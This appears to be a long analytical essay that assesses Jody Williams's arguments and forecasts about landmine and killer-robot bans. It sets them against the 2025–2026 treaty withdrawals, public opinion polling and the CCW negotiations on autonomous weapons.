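In 2016 Williams told Mitra that the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns had both succeeded because governments negotiated outside the UN. She said that consensus "really means dictatorship by one", and she found it appalling that a single country could hold up all the others. She described a treaty as only a contract, which the world's governments could negotiate in her living room if her house were big enough. She said that the countries opposed to a mine ban were horrified when the talks left the UN, because they lost control of the negotiations.

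Wareham, who has seen governments negotiate in a football stadium in Dublin and a conference hall in Oslo, agrees that the place does not matter. She believes the United States allowed talks on killer robots in the CCW because it thought it could control the talks there. If she is right, staying in the CCW gives the governments with the most to lose a say over how far the talks go. Leaving would at least let the other governments write a strong text.

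The objection to such a treaty is that it binds only the states that need it least. China, India and Russia took no part in the landmine negotiations, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text and never joined. In 2016 Williams named the United States, Israel, Russia and China as countries that liked the idea of killer robots. A treaty without them would leave most of the important programmes unrestricted. This has already happened with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which a similar coalition of campaigners and willing governments won but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

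Williams replies that stigma also restrains governments that never sign. She told Smith that the mine ban had stigmatised the weapon so thoroughly that countries outside the treaty "pretty much obey it, including the US, China, Russia". In IPS's *World Moving Towards a “Devastating Marriage” of Artificial Intelligence & Weapons* (2021), she said that President Obama's policy had brought the United States very close to complying without signing. Her reply was reasonable in 2014, when few armies were still laying mines and the trade in them had almost stopped, even though several of the largest military powers had not signed.

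### The mine ban since 2014

In 2014 Williams hoped that the landmine campaign would no longer exist in fifteen years, and perhaps would not even be needed at the treaty's next five-yearly review. The campaign still exists, and its latest annual report counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84 per cent were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the total the highest for any year since 2020 and attributes it partly to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines.

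The total by itself is a poor measure of the treaty. Half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which was a member, and Syria's figure rose partly because families were returning home across old minefields. When an interviewer asked Williams in 2021 about an earlier total of 5,554, she said it showed how long it takes to clean up after a war. Members of the treaty missed their goal of a mine-free world by 2025, but Landmine Monitor (2025) reported that 31 of them had finished clearing their land by then. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, puts the year's clearance at 163 square kilometres of land and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed.

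The behaviour of governments is a better test of stigma, and it now weakens her argument. Russia, one of the three states outside the treaty that she praised in 2014, has laid mines widely in Ukraine. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that a US directive of December 2025 aimed to expand American use of landmines. Only China remains of her three examples. The campaign's researchers found new mine use in Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, but did not list China.

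Ukraine, a member of the treaty, told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's application during the war, which the treaty does not permit. Five other members have left, citing the threat from Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be members on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson says this is the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. The mine ban had 166 members on 1 December 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). It now has 162, because those five have left and Lebanon has joined.

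Williams has opposed the withdrawals from the start. Kassam's *'It's really mind-boggling' Nobel laureate's reaction* (2025) reported her response to the plans in April 2025. LRT's *Nobel laureates urge Baltics, Poland and Finland to reconsider landmine treaty withdrawal* (2025) recounts that she then drafted an appeal to the five governments, and that Lech Wałęsa, a former president of Poland, was among those who endorsed it. In all, 101 laureates signed the final version. According to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), Tun Channereth, the Cambodian landmine survivor who had accepted the campaign's share of the 1997 prize, delivered the appeal to the treaty's president in June 2025.

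In the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Nobel Laureates Back the Ban on Antipersonnel Landmines* (2025), Williams said that landmines "do not stop an invasion or influence the outcome of a war" and only maim or kill the people of the country that lays them. The landmine campaign made the same military argument in the 1990s, but the five governments no longer believe it. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025), a brief for an Estonian think tank, describes mines as shaping the battlefield in Ukraine. Its military analysis also covers anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, so it does not refute her claim about antipersonnel mines. Her claim is still too sweeping, because a small country with a long border may find mines worth having even if they only slow an attacker.

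Some of the stigma has survived. The five governments gave six months' notice and left lawfully instead of staying in the treaty and laying mines in secret. At least 22 other members objected. Ukraine looked for a legal justification, which suggests it still cares about appearing to obey the treaty. But stigma worked best while governments thought they could do without mines, and it did not stop Russia once Russia was fighting a large war, or neighbours who feared being attacked next. Governments that consider autonomous weapons far more useful than mines would have even more reason to ignore the stigma.

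Campaigners have started to revise the method. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide that Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote with several campaigns, recommends new approaches to messages, partners and tactics while keeping the movement's basic principles. This is compatible with Williams's account, since she and her colleagues invented the original method by responding to whatever governments did.

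## Her claim that the weapons are not inevitable, and what governments have done

If armies will acquire killer robots whatever anyone does, Williams's campaign for a treaty against them is a waste of effort. She answered this objection most fully in a statement of 20 October 2015, a month before CCW members decided whether to continue their talks.

Williams wrote that people who keep calling the weapons inevitable want to have a "deadening effect" on those who object. She argued that killer robots are inevitable only if everyone who thinks they are wrong does nothing. She also rejected the argument that armies need them, calling the need "specious at best" because no army had fielded one. But once one army did, she argued, the need would become real and an arms race would follow.

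Her argument that the weapons are not inevitable is weaker than it sounds. Opponents will certainly lose if they do nothing, but they may still lose if they act. And not everyone who predicts the weapons wants to discourage resistance. An officer may expect them because cheap electronics make them easy to build, and he could be right even if he would prefer a ban.

The argument about military need is better because it explains why timing matters. A government gives up far more by banning a weapon its enemy is already using than by banning one nobody has. But she was wrong to suggest that the need would come only from the weapons themselves. Armies also want autonomy because jamming cuts the radio link to a piloted drone, and they would want it for that reason even if no rival had killer robots.

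### Plain speech, and whom she blames

Williams uses this argument to urge people to act. "Anything is inevitable if you do nothing to stop it," she told *The Guardian* in 2019, according to Robitzki's *Meet the People Fighting Back Against Militarized Killer Robots*. On *America: A History* in 2025, she advised listeners to get up "off your ass", work out what agitates them most and join a group already working on it. She also told a story from fourth grade, when a popular boy forced an awkward newcomer off the playground while about twenty children watched. She was shaking, but she told him he had no right to decide who played, and he backed down. She concludes that people who stay silent are complicit.

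Her account of who is responsible has changed. In 2015 she blamed the close relationship between defence contractors and the military, along with academics and lawyers who supplied elaborate reasons why nobody could stop the technology. In 2019 she told *The Guardian*, "It's men getting hard-ons over new weapons," and said they built them simply because they could. When her 2025 interviewer asked why such campaigns were necessary, she blamed "toxic masculinity" and gave Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats as an example.

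The older explanation is more useful because campaigners can trace contracts and lobby against budgets, whereas it is hard to know what a treaty negotiator should do about masculinity. Masculinity also explains little about which governments resist a treaty, since men run most of the governments on both sides. Polling supports the masculinity explanation only slightly. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) found that 26 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women supported using the weapons, but similar shares opposed them, at 60 per cent of men and 63 per cent of women.

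Nobody seems to have measured whether Williams's style changes minds. Her plainness probably helps with audiences who would never sit through a discussion of CCW procedure, and people need no expertise to follow her advice to join a group. Her mockery is riskier, because an officer who wants robots so that fewer of his soldiers die will not recognise himself in it and will have an easy reason to stop listening. This risk matters less if the aim is to rouse the public and win over sympathetic governments, as it was with landmines.

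### What the public thinks

Most people polled agreed with her. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports an online survey of 18,795 people, conducted for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign from 26 November to 7 December 2018. Ipsos told respondents that the weapons would choose and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones, and asked how they felt about their use in war. Across the 26 countries, 61 per cent opposed it, 22 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure. Majorities opposed it in the United States (52 per cent), Russia (59 per cent) and China (60 per cent). Israelis were evenly split, with 41 per cent on each side, and half of Indian respondents supported it.

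Two-thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, which is Williams's central argument. Some 54 per cent worried the weapons would be unaccountable and 45 per cent that they would malfunction. Amnesty International, a member of the Campaign, pointed out that opposition had been 56 per cent in January 2017. But that survey covered 23 countries, so some of the rise may come from the change in countries. Ipsos again found 61 per cent opposition in its third survey, which covered 28 countries and ended in January 2021.

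More recent polls have asked about rules instead. In an October 2026 survey by the polling firm Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents favoured a treaty on AI weapons (cited in Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In the United States, 75 per cent of respondents to a poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force (Rocco, *New Poll*). These majorities are larger than Ipsos's, but respondents were agreeing to less, because someone could support both a treaty and human judgement and still want their own army to have autonomous weapons.

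The Ipsos question also gave people no military reason to want the weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that most, including most military personnel, opposed the weapons, as she recounts in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, then used a version of her question in a survey experiment, giving people different scenarios and comparing their answers. His *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) concluded that opposition depended on the circumstances. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms "go away" if adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. People were also more supportive when he described costs and benefits instead of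 morality, even if he told them the weapons would be less effective than human forces.

Carpenter objected to treating such answers as a measure of public conscience. She has a point, because people may accept a weapon out of fear and still think it wrong, as many do with nuclear weapons. But Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, suggest that opposition may come as much from doubts that the weapons would work as from moral feeling. If so, opposition could shrink as the technology improves. The experiments also have limits. According to Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, almost all of them used American respondents, and many described attacks on terrorists, which may have inflated approval.

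Horowitz's result fits Williams's warning about military need. Citizens, like generals, seem to want the weapons more once an enemy has them, so the Campaign's majority is probably least secure at the point when the Campaign most needs it. The majority also hasn't been enough by itself. Most Russians and Americans in the 2018 sample opposed the weapons, but their governments have done more than any others to prevent a treaty.

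### From a ban to rules on human control

In a 2015 statement, Williams called the Campaign "instrumental" in the quick start of talks, and she has also claimed that there would have been no talks without it. The dates partly support her. The Campaign launched in April 2013, CCW members agreed that November to discuss the weapons, and diplomats spent nine days on them over 2014 and 2015. But Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, also called for national moratoriums in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Without the Campaign, governments would probably still have discussed the weapons, but later and with less publicity.

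Informal meetings continued until 2016, when CCW members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed urgent negotiations on a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Meaningful human control means that a person understands and judges each use of force well enough to be responsible for it. At the CCW meeting that November, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States refused to begin treaty talks, according to Amnesty International.

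The three governments had asked for something different from the Campaign's original demand. In 2015 Williams wanted states to ban the weapons pre-emptively, and in January 2019 Amnesty still described the aim as a total ban on developing, producing and using them. The coalition, Stop Killer Robots, now calls for new law "to ensure human control over force". It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. The ICRC takes a similar position.

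This is a better demand. It leaves room for missile defences, for which Williams never had a clear rule, and it doesn't depend on machines continuing to make mistakes. It has also made agreement easier. About 30 states supported a ban in 2020. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 supported a binding instrument halfway through the November 2026 conference. The two totals aren't directly comparable, though, because a government can support rules on human control and still keep many of the weapons that a full ban would prohibit.

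### How the Geneva text shrank

In 2023, CCW members asked the expert group to draw up elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The Dutch chair circulated a "rolling text" and kept revising it. By September 2025, 42 states considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

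US and Russian diplomats then spent the last 15 hours of the September 2026 session rewriting the text, *The Washington Post* reported. They deleted wording that required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they also removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) adds that each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and made changes faster than smaller delegations could follow.

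No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions on autonomous weapons have won large majorities. In December 2024, 166 states voted for one and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to advance to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with nine abstentions. Løvold reports that the United States and Israel joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in voting against. These resolutions put political pressure on the CCW but do not bind it.

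The United States, Russia and Israel say that the existing laws of war are sufficient, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026). Their argument has some force, since those laws apply to every weapon and already forbid indiscriminate attacks. But the laws do not expressly require a person to approve each target, and the September deletions suggest that the United States and Russia do not want them to. Supporters of a treaty want an explicit requirement. In an interview for NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, repeated the organisation's concern about wounded and surrendering soldiers. Human rights groups also fear that the technology will become cheap enough for terrorists.

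The disagreement intensified at the CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol, a new binding part of the convention, within a year. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees proposed 2028 instead. The United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and some formal meetings never took place.

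*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way on the wording. On Friday the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia rejected those words too. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

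The final decision gives government experts until 2028 to report on an instrument and leaves open whether it will be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that favoured new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Stop Killer Robots had told states beforehand to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that states accepted such a mandate because they feared leaving with nothing.

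Russia and the United States were reluctant, and EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France proposed a mixture of binding and non-binding parts. In 2026 Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, which must have particularly disappointed Williams. In 2019 she and Wareham were lobbying German leaders, hoping Germany would be the first country in Europe to ban the weapons, and its foreign minister had called the weapons an attack on humanity itself.

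Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should prepare to negotiate outside the UN framework, which Williams had recommended ten years earlier. No government appears to have publicly proposed such talks in the two weeks since the conference. The seven countries behind the October proposal are obvious candidates to propose them, but they would have to decide that a treaty without the main producers is worth having.

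### Her forecasts and the weapons now in use

Williams said in 2012 that killer robots did not yet exist, and in 2015 that no military had fielded them. Both statements were true of the weapons she had in mind, but false under the ICRC's wider definition, which includes ships' missile defences. South Korea's sentry guns make the 2015 statement less clearly true, even under her narrower definition.

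By 2016 Williams thought the weapons were about to arrive. That forecast was too early for ordinary battlefield use, because drones still could not distinguish targets on their own in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Goose's 2012 estimate of ten to thirty years has held up better.

In 2025 Williams said the campaign had been "a tough battle", as anyone could see from the fighting in Ukraine. The remark is too vague to score as a forecast, but it fairly described where the war was heading. If she meant that killer robots were already common there, the evidence did not yet support her, since most drones still had human pilots.

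Accounts of what armies use today conflict. NPR reported in November 2026 that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza, and that some experts thought weapons that could choose targets and kill by themselves were months away. The investigation that Meduza summarised describes Russian drones that choose what to hit. The investigation is the stronger evidence on that weapon because it rests partly on an examination of a drone's code. NPR's description may still be right about most of the other weapons.

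Some of the most consequential uses of AI fall outside Williams's definition. *The Washington Post* reported, according to InternetUA, that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A system that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon if a person decides on each attack. But at that rate, the system identified a target about every minute and a half, so even if many officers shared the work, they may have had little time to question its proposals.

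Williams's prediction of an arms race has held up better than the dates she gave. Russia and Ukraine are both using or testing drones that choose targets, and in October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. President Trump had ordered an update of the Pentagon's 2023 rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days that June, but no new version was public by late September. Thirteen years of campaigning did not keep the weapons off the battlefield. Their wider use is not inevitable, because governments can still decide how many to build and whether to aim them at people, but each army that adopts them makes a ban harder for the next one to accept.
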